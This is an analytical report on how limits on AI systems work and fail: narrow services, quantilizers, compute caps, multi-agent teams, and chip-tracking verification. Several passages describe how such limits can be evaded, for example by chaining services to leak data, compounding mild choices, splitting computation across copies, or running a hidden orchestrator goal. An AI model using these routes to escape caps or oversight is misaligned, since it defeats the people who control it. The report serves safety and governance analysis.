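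For high-risk domains, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more practical arrangement for companies that keep their model weights private. A company could filter hazardous knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. This makes use of the filtered model's ability to work with a passage it has just read. A vaccine researcher could have the full system while everyone else used the same model without the database. The company would still have to decide whom to trust, and anyone it trusted wrongly would have a system as dangerous as an unfiltered one.

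In the essay, Mateusz was optimistic partly because AI abilities were so uneven in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect tic-tac-toe. Mateusz acknowledged that this might not last. Leading models have since improved in many fields at once, so a developer who wants a system with gaps in its abilities will probably have to create them, by filtering or by training a specialist. The gaps must also remain when the model is used in a larger product, where new tools or other software could fill them.

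## Do the limits survive when many limited steps or systems are combined?

Suppose a company lets one AI service read a customer's mailbox but not send messages, and lets another send messages but not read the mailbox. Neither service alone can leak the customer's mail, but if a program passes text from the first to the second, the combined system can leak all of it without either service breaking a rule. Limits on how hard a system optimizes can fail in a similar way, because a series of mild choices can add up to an extreme one.

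### How narrow services add up to a general system

Drexler's collection of bounded services relies on such combinations. A coordinating program, often called an orchestrator, splits a request into subtasks and sends each to a service that can handle it. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in a space with many dimensions, so the program can pick the service nearest to each task. If none is near enough, a service that develops other services can create a suitable one.

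He intends the combined services to be general. He writes that a broad, integrated and extensible set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", even if each service is as narrow as a translator. He compares it to a company, where specialists in chemistry, finance and engineering together do what none of them could do alone. Limiting each service's tasks therefore hardly limits the tasks the whole set can do.

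Whether a system counts as narrow also depends on where one draws its boundary. Drexler cites a translation system that contains thousands of small networks and a component that sends each fragment of a sentence to several of them. The small networks specialized during training, without anyone assigning them roles. The whole system does one job, but it is already a combination of many specialized networks.

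### Does the whole stay manageable?

Drexler argues that limits can survive when systems are combined, because a collection of services need not act as a single agent with a single goal. Services can compete and criticize each other's work, while people decide what the system is for. A single general agent would need much the same division of labour internally, where it would be harder for people to inspect. He concedes that coupled services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour, and that there is no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

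In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) replied that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gave his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing, and the writing kept changing that impression. It is hard to see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the text.

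A system could learn its own way of dividing such work, but then people might not understand what each part does. Ngo points out that if doing useful computation were enough to count as a "service", each lobe of the human brain would qualify, and nobody would call a brain safe for that reason. He expects designs whose parts people can understand to be outcompeted by designs that learn their own structure.

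Ngo's most serious objection concerns the orchestrator, which would need broad knowledge of the world to combine services well on unfamiliar jobs, and might need to plan and monitor its work over long periods. If it pursued a goal of its own, it could use every service to do so. He guesses that Drexler would build the orchestrator from bounded services too, but that again raises the question of whether a system divided this way can compete.

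Commercial pressure could also lead companies to combine limited AI services. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one service recommends or on the way another carries it out, Ngo sees little reason for the company to keep the executive. The company might then combine the services into one system and tell it to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

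Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report raises a related doubt about jobs with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense drawn from thousands of subjects. Drexler accepts that some services will need such general knowledge, but doesn't think this will make them agents. Alexander wonders whether general knowledge can stay separate from agency, because a good thinker also chooses what to read and whom to ask. He expects pressure to build agents if services turn out to be less effective than agents.

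If an orchestrator always sends a document to a translator, then to a spelling checker, then to a person, its designers can list everything the system does, and the limits on the parts do much to limit the whole. An orchestrator that decides for itself which services to call, in what order and for how long, is much closer to the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

Language models have made that kind of orchestrator much easier to build. Drexler revisited his proposal in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and acknowledged that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a unified system would be more complicated to build, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. But he still considered a single powerful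 agent riskier than an equally capable group of systems with focused roles, and he took language models as evidence that general ability makes specialization easier.

That is true of performance, but it changes what limits the system. In the 2019 picture, a translation service might be unable to plan a vehicle's route. A language model instructed to translate probably can plan one, so its limits come from its instructions and permissions. If the orchestrator changes the instructions, the same model can do a different job.

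### Six mild steps

This problem can be stated more exactly for limits on how hard a system optimizes. If a quantilizer chooses a whole plan at *q* = 0.1, its expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. If it instead chooses each of six successive steps at *q* = 0.1, each choice can make an action ten times more likely, so the chance of a particular sequence and the expected harm can both rise by a factor of 10⁶.

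In the example of the utility company's coding agent, suppose the grid has six safety settings. A human engineer loosens each one independently one time in ten, and a blackout happens only if all six are loose. The engineer therefore causes a blackout, on average, once in a million rounds of changes. Now suppose loosening a setting always raises the proxy score. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that handles the settings one at a time loosens all six and causes a blackout in every round. If the same quantilizer chooses all six settings as one plan, it causes a blackout, on average, at most once in 100,000 rounds.

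The result is much better if the harms are separate. If each loose setting did one unit of damage regardless of the others, the engineer would cause 0.6 units on average and the step-by-step quantilizer would cause six, which is the same tenfold increase as for a single choice. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) makes roughly this assumption to extend quantilizing to a series of decisions. It treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy.

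But the assumption that harms are separate is a strong one. In one example from the literature on quantilizers, a program buys or sells a single share every minute, with both choices equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as software. At *q* = 0.5 the trading program can at most double the chance of each choice, but doubling raises that chance from one half to certainty. The trading program can therefore write any software of a million bits, including a dangerous AI.

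A developer could keep the total factor at ten over six steps by setting *q* at about 0.68 for each step, since 0.68⁶ is about 0.1, but this would make the system much weaker. If every step offers 1,000 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 1,000, the average score per step is about 660, compared with 950 at *q* = 0.1 and 500 for imitation. Choosing from the top tenth of whole plans gives the same guarantee and averages a little over 700 per step. For a hundred steps, *q* would have to be about 0.98, which is almost pure imitation.

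Choosing whole plans is therefore better where possible, but a system that has to react to events can't write out every step beforehand. It would have to choose among complete policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation that might arise, and there are far more policies than plans to draft and score.

Long chains also take the system into unfamiliar situations. After fifty unusually high-scoring steps, the grid may be in a state that no human engineer has ever produced. A model trained to imitate engineers then has to extrapolate what one would do, so the base distribution becomes less trustworthy as the guarantee gets weaker.

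### Selection outside the system

A system that makes one mild choice per run can become part of an intense search if somebody runs it repeatedly. Suppose the utility company asks a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 for 100 software patches and installs the one that does best in simulation. The quantilizer can make a given patch ten times more likely than it is under the base distribution, and picking the best of 100 can multiply that by another 100. The bound on expected hidden harm is then 1,000 times the base distribution's expected hidden harm. An inspector who examined only the quantilizer's decision rule would miss this, because the rule is working as designed.

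A person can apply this selection unintentionally. An editor who asks for fifty headlines and keeps the one with the most clicks is doing best-of-50 sampling, with clicks as the proxy. A reviewer who can recognize a harmful patch reduces the danger by rejecting it. But human selection is dangerous when the person uses the same flawed measure as the system, or one with similar errors.

The effect of running many copies of a system in parallel depends on how their work is used. If 1,000 copies each do a separate job with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about one in a thousand, which is the ordinary risk of using a system more often. But if all 1,000 copies attempt the same job and a program keeps the best attempt, the group optimizes much harder than any single copy.

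Best-of-*n* sampling is particularly easy to divide across machines. If a cap allowed each machine to draft only one answer, no machine could select among answers by itself, but 1,024 machines could draft one each and a simple program could pick the one with the top score. This would be equivalent to running best-of-1,024 on one machine, with the same 8.6 bits of KL divergence. A cap on each machine restricts a search much more when every step depends on the one before, because extra machines have to wait for earlier steps to finish.

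### Do groups of AI agents outperform their members?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general. The agents might work together like employees of a company, or interact only through a market, where prices combine information that no single participant has. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) argues that safety testing each agent separately therefore leaves the combined system unchecked.

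Experiments so far give a more modest picture. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Coordination added 58% overhead for the leanest team design and 515% for the heaviest, which did about six times the work of a single agent. The number of reasoning turns grew as a power of the number of agents, while more messages between agents brought diminishing returns.

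Adding members therefore does not guarantee a better result. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which concerns teams of agents that develop web software, reports that earlier studies found benefits from more agents, but later ones found that the gains leveled off or reversed as groups grew. Proposed explanations include redundant work, too little variety among the agents and coordination overhead. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand copies may be only as useful as a much smaller number of independent attempts.

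This is only partly reassuring for anyone who relies on limits for each agent, because the performance of a combined system is hard to predict. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's performance from the ability of its model, the properties of the task and measurements of how the agents coordinated. On data left out of the fit, the equation explained only 37% of the variation in performance. A developer who had tested only the individual agents would know even less about how the combined system would perform, because they would not have the coordination measurements.

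A group of agents could also improve suddenly. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models agents that share resources such as a task queue and get in each other's way if they choose the same action, so they gain by taking different roles. In the model, better routing or clearer messages can tip the whole group into coordination even if the agents themselves don't change. Tests of individual agents would miss this. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that commercial agent teams have such a tipping point, but it is a reason to repeat safety tests whenever the software connecting the agents changes.

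### How each limit affects the other

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, warns that pushing an AI system very hard in autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks. This differs from how hard a system optimizes, though developers often raise competence by optimizing harder. The small networks that learned a hard task only after training on easier ones fit the pattern Aguirre describes. If it holds widely, a developer who tries to build the best possible specialized system may end up with a general one.

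A narrow task can also make a limit on optimization easier to accept. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, yet it is superhuman at predicting protein structures. A compute cap could block larger general models while still allowing a system like AlphaFold. Short tasks also help, because hidden harm can multiply with each step. At *q* = 0.1, it can grow by a factor of up to 1,000 over three steps and up to a million over six.

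Compute caps may encourage developers to build systems out of limited parts. Aguirre notes that modular systems can take more engineering than one large network trained with massive computation. A cap rules out the large network, so the extra engineering becomes worthwhile. He hopes for composite systems that people can follow, where the whole is general and highly capable but no part is both.

However, if the cap applies to each model, the easiest way to comply is to divide a large system into many small models, whose combined search could be as intense as before. Aguirre proposes capping both the total computation that goes into any output and the rate of computation, with the rate cap starting at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Two thousand copies running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would each use a thousandth of the permitted rate but together use twice that rate. The rate cap would stop them only if the regulator counted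 them as one system.

### What a limit on the whole must count

Bits are the natural unit for measuring selection, because they add when probabilities multiply. Choosing at *q* = 0.1 uses up to 3.3 bits. A company that allowed ten bits for a job could take three such steps, or one such step followed by a choice among 100 results, but not both. The count has to include retries and choices people make. Because it is a worst-case measure, a developer who can show that one step's harm doesn't depend on the others could safely allow more bits.

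The total for computation should include every copy that contributed to a result, even those whose drafts the system discarded. A best-of-1,024 answer may look like the work of one short run, but the system did 1,024 runs to produce it.

The danger often comes from the connections between services, so a combined list of their permissions is not enough. In the mailbox example, reading and sending are harmless as long as no information can pass between them. The company therefore has to record which services can exchange data or instructions, and treat any connected group as having all the permissions of its members. It could then block the connection, or require a person to approve each message sent through it.

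An orchestrator is the obvious place to keep these counts if every request passes through it. But an agent that can hire outside services, or start new agents on another company's computers, can have part of the work done without the orchestrator counting it. In the market that *Distributional AGI Safety* describes, there may be no orchestrator, and each company would see only its own agents staying within their limits.

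## How much performance does each limit cost?

A limit on an AI system can have three drawbacks. The system may do the same job less well, as when a chatbot with less time to reason writes a weaker legal memo. It may become unable to do some jobs at all. Its developer may also lose customers to a rival that accepts no limit, even if the system works nearly as well as before. The first two drawbacks affect users whatever other companies do, while the third depends on rivals.

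### General models and specialists at the same work

Confining a system to one field could reduce its performance even in that field if specialists are not always better than general models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. Protein design had looked like a field where specialists were better, and OpenAI had built one for it, GPT-4b micro, in 2025.

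In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialized models then supplied amino-acid sequences for these shapes and chose which candidates to make. Of the 322 proteins tested, 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding, including at least one for each target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), points out that RFdiffusion, a specialized model from 2023, achieved 19% in its original paper. The two figures come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable, but GPT-6.2 also scored slightly below RFdiffusion in a computer test of three-dimensional design. An unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7% in that test, compared with RFdiffusion's 27.8%.

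General models have a clearer lead in docking, predicting how a small molecule, such as a drug, fits onto a protein. According to 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 was right about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialist model DiffDock-L. A laboratory limited to narrow systems might therefore have lost little performance in designing binders but a great deal in docking.

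Specialized AI systems do much better than general ones at some office work. In Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), a company that adapts open-weight models to particular jobs compares its own systems with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Test | Best score of Opus 5.5, and cost per task | Best score of Noeri's specialist, and cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | 55.4%, $0.52 | 66.0%, $0.13 |
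| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 35.8%, $0.39 | 50.4%, $0.02 |
| Harvey LAB (law) | 18.5%, $6.40 | 40.5%, $0.92 |

Noeri has a stake in these results. Its systems had also been trained on each kind of work, though not on the test tasks themselves. Even if the specialists' work were actually no better, they would still be four to nineteen times cheaper.

A company can sometimes save money without training a new model. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a banking-benchmark experiment that adapted the instructions to each model and, in one setup, sent difficult cases to a larger model. The 7% excludes developers' time, and the method needs some way to tell successful runs from failed ones. If the frontier model cost 50 cents a task, the method would save 46.5 cents, so $10,000 of developers' time would pay for itself after about 21,500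 tasks. A bank would soon handle that many routine enquiries, but unusual ones are too rare to recover the expense.

This calculation suggests that narrow systems fall short for users whose jobs are rare or combine fields in unusual ways. A firm with three common jobs can buy a specialist system for each, but a firm with a thousand rare jobs can't, and neither can someone whose job mixes law, chemistry and bookkeeping in ways nobody planned for. If each system is confined to one field, such work mostly doesn't get done.

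### Why broad training helps narrow work

*Transfer* is the improvement in one task that comes from training on others. A network that learns to predict text about many subjects develops internal components that several tasks can share, such as ways to do arithmetic or follow a long argument. It then needs far fewer examples to learn a narrow task, because it only has to learn how to use these components instead of building them from nothing. The small networks that learned a hard counting task only after practising easier ones probably benefited in the same way.

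OpenAI offers a similar explanation for its protein results. The models' written reasoning and code suggest that they draw on mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as biology. If so, transfer should help most where specialized data is scarce. Губайловский reports in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками* that general Claude models predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialized networks did, which fits this idea.

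Most commercial specialists benefit from transfer too. Noeri's specialists start from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general language model, and OpenAI started GPT-4b micro from a smaller version of its general model GPT-4o. The table above compares two kinds of broadly trained system, one of which has had extra training for the job. It is good evidence that a company can restrict a system's *permitted* tasks without losing quality, but not that a model trained only on law could do legal work equally well.

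The performance lost by restricting *competence* depends on how much the job requires knowledge of the excluded subject. Rathi and Radford's medical filter barely affected most other subjects, but it would have ruined a model meant for doctors. RFdiffusion can design proteins without being able to read text, so systems in some fields don't need most human knowledge. But the docking result suggests that even in those fields, developers may be giving up more performance each year by keeping their systems narrow.

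### What a tenfold cut in computing would lose

Developers can limit optimization at run time by capping the number of tokens a model may use on a job. For short tasks that a program can check, developers can calculate the lost performance with simple probability. Suppose the model may retry until it succeeds or reaches the cap, and each attempt is independent. If it solves a task on 30% of attempts, a cap that allows ten attempts instead of 100 lowers its chance of success from nearly 100% to 97%. If it solves the task on only 1% of attempts, the same cap lowers its chance from 63% to under 10%.

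Long tasks are different because each one tends to need a certain amount of work. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies fairly little between runs, on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on each task therefore rises fairly suddenly around a particular token budget, and averaging over many tasks produces a smooth curve. Many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt, because an agent limited to one million tokens will almost always fail a task that usually takes ten million.

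*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that, with a cap of 115,000 output tokens, one model completed only 1 of 48 runs in which it had to construct a simulation, because it used up its budget before writing anything. On two of the tasks, doubling the cap raised successes from 1 of 8 runs to 4 of 4. The instructions in these runs still stated the old cap, so the improvement came from the extra tokens, not from telling the model it had more. Telling the model at every step how many tokens remained made no significant difference.

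AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rose with the time a human expert would need, although individual tasks varied a lot around the trend. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that such a rise needn't mean that AI systems are searching harder. Longer jobs take both people and machines more work, and no program can contain fewer tokens than its shortest version. A token cap, like a time limit, therefore restricts action scope as well as search.

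The effort settings of commercial models show how well a model performs when it can finish the task but has less time to reason. The table below uses Noeri's published scores for two general models at their lowest and highest tested effort settings. The last column assumes that each tenfold reduction in spending lowers the score by the same number of points.

| Test and model | Lowest effort | Highest effort | Estimated loss from a tenfold cut |
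|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench, Opus 5.5 | 52.1%, $0.13 | 55.4%, $0.52 | 5.5 points |
| PRBench, GPT-6.2 Sol | 37.0%, $0.015 | 40.2%, $0.060 | 5.4 points |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, Opus 5.5 | 29.1%, $0.07 | 35.8%, $0.39 | 9.2 points |
| Harvey LAB, Opus 5.5 | 16.3%, $2.35 | 18.5%, $6.40 | 5.1 points |
| Harvey LAB, GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.0%, $0.33 | 7.7%, $1.29 | The entire score |

These estimates are rough, because no pair of settings spans a full factor of ten and the scores have sampling errors of one to four points. Noeri's commercial interest matters less here, since each row compares a model with itself. Opus 5.5 would lose about a tenth of its PRBench score but over a quarter of its score on the other two tests. The weaker model would lose nearly everything on the hardest test, so a cap that has little effect on a strong model can make a weaker one useless.

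Software agents lose much more. *FC-SWE* (2026) let agents retry 500 programming tasks up to 11 times. The base agent used an average of 8.2 million tokens per task to solve half the tasks and 13.6 million to solve 60%, which took up to ten attempts per task. Cutting the larger figure tenfold would leave 1.36 million tokens, less than an average attempt used. An agent with better training solved 60% of the tasks with 5.1 million tokens per task, so training can make up for losing nearly two thirds of the tokens at run time. But that training was reinforcement learning, so it replaced optimization at run time with more optimization beforehand. The experiment also stopped retrying a task once an attempt succeeded. A user who can't reliably recognize success would gain less from retries, and so lose less from a cap.

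For cybersecurity, capping tokens seems to reduce performance more as models improve. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, published in January 2026, testers found that nearly all of two models' successes came within 2.5 million tokens. AISI found that newer models continue to gain at higher budgets, where older models gain less. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets* gives an example in which the success rate rises from 5% at two million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If the rise is steady on a logarithmic scale, cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to five million would lower the success rate from 30% to about 12%. At the quoted average of about $10 for a 50-million-token run, the cut would save only about $9 per run.

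In automated research, how much a token cap reduces performance depends on the task and the method. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) compared several methods at 25% and 100% of their token budgets. On one task, speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip, no method's score rose by more than 0.02 after the first quarter of the budget. On four software engineering tasks, the paper's own method was behind the strongest alternative at 25% and ahead of it at 100%. A developer who tested only small budgets would have thought that a cap reduced performance very little, because the method that benefits most from a large budget would have looked inferior.

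A cap on training computation also lowers performance, though a developer can partly make up for it with more computation at run time. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as much at run time to reach the same score. Long, hard tasks need even more. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of run-time computation. A cap on training can therefore put some tasks out of reach unless the developer finds a more efficient way to train.

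### When less optimization costs nothing

A smaller budget doesn't reduce performance if the system had already stopped improving. The Decoder reports that every model plateaued within the standard budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. AISI found that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and very little where feedback is late or missing.

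Several comparisons suggest that tokens hardly matter for software agents either, but they are much weaker evidence than tests that change an enforced cap on the same tasks. On *SREGym* (2026), which tests agents that repair faults in running computer systems, one agent came within six points of the best while using a small fraction of the tokens. *BeyondSWE* (2026) found that success rises with tokens at first, then levels off or falls, as many long runs repeat the same exploration or make ineffective repairs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found no benefit from higher token use, but it points out that harder tasks use more tokens, so longer runs may fail more often because the tasks are harder. When the cap itself was changed, the power electronics agents did far worse under the tighter one.

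A cap can also do no harm because it only prevents spending that would be poor value. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes the common practice of reporting a model's score at the point where extra spending brings very little, and notes that this works badly when scores keep rising. It also proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which hiring people becomes more cost-effective than spending more on agents. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A cap above the horizon would matter little to a sensible buyer, who would already have switched to people, though people may take longer.

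Optimizing less can improve results if the system is exploiting errors in its proxy. We can calculate the effect from the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-*n* sampling, for example for a case where true quality peaks at 1,000 drafts.

| Cut in the number of drafts | Share of the best possible gain before the cut | Share after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 to 6,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 1,000 to 100 | 100% | 95% |
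| 100 to 10 | 95% | 74% |
| 10 to 1 | 74% | 0% |

The first cut improves quality and the second lowers it very little, and each saves 90% of the computing. The last two give up real gains in quality. The proxy score falls in all four rows, so a developer who watches only that score will think every cut does harm. If the score were perfectly accurate, every cut would lower quality.

Whether a cap reduces performance depends mainly on who or what checks the work. If a program proves that an answer is correct, or hidden tests cover everything the user cares about, more attempts bring real improvement, which a cap would prevent. If a reward model scores essays, further optimization may already be making them worse.

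### Do restricted tools lose to agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern makes the best-known argument that limits reduce performance too much. Here, a *tool AI* only provides information, and people approve and carry out every action, while an *agent AI* acts on its own. Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will beat them commercially.

The commercial argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. The person may also stop improving the results. Human players once helped chess programs by choosing among their suggestions, but by about 2007 they increasingly won because the opposing human made mistakes. Users also want the result more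 than the advice. A driver with a good route still has to drive, while a self-driving car does the driving for them.

Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can choose not to act and so behave like a tool. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool. It will often be better, because choosing what to do also helps a system learn. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will learn faster if it can choose to see more cats. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

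This is a strong argument against requiring human approval for everything, but it has little bearing on task breadth. AlphaGo improved by acting within Go and didn't need to do anything else. Many of the actions Gwern describes, such as choosing training examples or deciding how long to compute, happen inside the system or its training. A developer can allow these and still prevent the system from making payments or accessing the network.

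The proof also assumes that an agent learns when not to act and that its score counts every kind of harm. If the score is a flawed proxy, more freedom gives the agent more ways to exploit the flaw. One of Gwern's examples is encouraging for limits on how hard a system optimizes, because it shows that very mild optimization can capture most of the benefit in some problems. In queueing theory, sending each customer to the shorter of two randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest expected wait, while choosing among three or more adds comparatively little.

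One reply to Gwern is that buyers often care more about rare disasters than about average performance. Suppose an unrestricted agent saves a company $5 per job compared with a restricted one, but has an extra one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. The extra expected loss is $10 per job, which exceeds the saving, so the company should prefer the restricted system. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of such losses may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. In high-speed trading, human approval is far too slow, which supports Gwern's view, but a firm can still let a program trade without approval while strictly limiting what it may buy and how much it may lose.

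Another reply, close to Drexler's view, is that specialization cuts costs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Companies will buy something cheaper for those tasks, and they can choose a narrow system even if no regulation requires it.

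So far, Gwern's prediction has held up well for autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies are building agents because agents make business sense and users want them. It covers the choice between general and specialized systems in less depth, and neither kind has won. Cheap specialized systems compete with general models on office work, but many of them are general models with extra training.

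### A cost that every rival shares

A firm that limits its AI system when its competitors don't can lose a much larger share of its sales than the system loses in performance. Customers choosing between two similar systems may nearly all take the slightly better one, so a three-point drop on a benchmark could cost the firm a third of its sales. If every firm accepted the same limit, customers would have no better system to switch to, and each firm would lose only what the missing performance was worth to its customers.

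Suppose two firms each earn $100 million a year without limits. If both adopt a limit, each earns $95 million. If only one does, it earns $60 million and its rival earns $130 million. Each firm earns more by refusing the limit, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it, although adopting it together would cost each only 5%. If the shared limit also prevented accidents that would have cost each firm $10 million, both would be better off with it, but each would still be tempted to abandon it. The firms therefore need an enforceable rule, because a promise is not enough.

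However, a firm with a large enough lead can limit effort and stay ahead. In Noeri's figures for PRBench, Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort still scored 12 points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol at its highest, though Opus cost about twice as much. Anthropic could therefore have accepted a limit on effort in that market without falling behind GPT-6.2 Sol. Such a lead can disappear with a rival's next release, so it is a weak basis for a lasting commitment.

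The same limit affects some firms more than others. The method in *Stateless Language Agents* was behind on all four software tasks at a quarter of the budget and ahead on all four at the full budget, so a cap at a quarter would have reversed the order. Firms whose systems make good use of large budgets would therefore oppose a common cap, while firms with efficient small models might welcome one. In the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects companies under a cap to put their resources into smaller systems that are better, more varied and more specialized.

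Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by keeping AI systems as controllable tools. He accepts that slower progress towards curing diseases would be a real loss, but argues that people could still get most of the benefits later, once someone finds a safe way to build more powerful systems. This seems plausible for office work, where narrow systems already do well. It is harder to accept for science, where general models have begun to overtake specialists and some patients can't wait. Applying a limit to all firms protects their market shares, but users still lose the work that no permitted system can do.

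The table below gives rough judgements for different types of use. Measurements support some of the entries on computing, but the last column is mostly inference.

| Type of use | Cost of limiting tasks and actions | Cost of a tenfold cut in run-time computing | Ground lost to rivals with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions and summaries | Very small | Usually small | Small, since price matters more than the last few points |
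| Routine legal, financial and office work | Small or negative, as specialists can be better and cheaper | About 5 to 9 points for a strong model, possibly everything for a weak one on hard tasks | Moderate |
| Long software projects | Small for a sandbox, large if the agent can't run its own code | Very large, because many tasks become impossible | Large |
| Protein and drug research | Small for excluding unrelated subjects, large for excluding related sciences | Unmeasured | Growing as general models improve |
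| Rare jobs that mix several fields | Large, because few specialists are worth building | Depends on the length of the job | Large |
| High-speed trading | Small for limits on size and losses, prohibitive for human approval | Probably small, as there is little time to search | Large if people must approve each trade |
| Writing or advice scored by a flawed reward model | Small for withholding tools it doesn't need | None past the peak, where quality may even improve | Small in true quality, larger if buyers trust the flawed score |

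## Can a cap on computing power be verified and enforced?

Firms will keep to a shared limit only if somebody can check that their rivals do too. Most limits on how hard a system optimizes are difficult to check. A quantilizer's *q*, for example, is a number in a program, and a company could show inspectors one value and run the system with another. Computing power is easier to check because it takes chips, buildings and electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments focus on it: a large training run draws a noticeable amount of power, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to particular buyers, and regulators can write a limit into law as a number of FLOP.

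Very few companies make AI chips, so a regulator could count new ones as they leave a handful of factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of their most advanced processors. Only ASML builds the lithography machines this requires. China is developing its own supply chain, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

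### How inspectors could check a cap

To verify a cap, governments would first have to find the chips. They could give each new chip an identifier and track it from the factory until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find any data centre with a capacity of at least 10,000 *H100-equivalents*, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

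A cap could fail even if only a small share of chips went missing. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Somebody who obtained 1% of these and connected them could repeat the entire training of DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in 2025, in under two days. Smuggling on this scale already seems to happen. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 96,000 H100s.

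Software could check where a registered chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

Inspectors would also have to watch the data centres. They can already visit, install cameras and read electricity meters. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used an average of about 150 kilowatts. But inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone, and Ansari found no published figures on how often relying on it would raise false alarms.

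To enforce a cap on training, inspectors need to know how much computation each run used. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures. Under one proposed check, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector then repeats the training for a few of those intervals and compares the results. This could confirm that the recorded run took place, but it couldn't rule out a second, unrecorded one, so inspectors would still have to know about all the chips.

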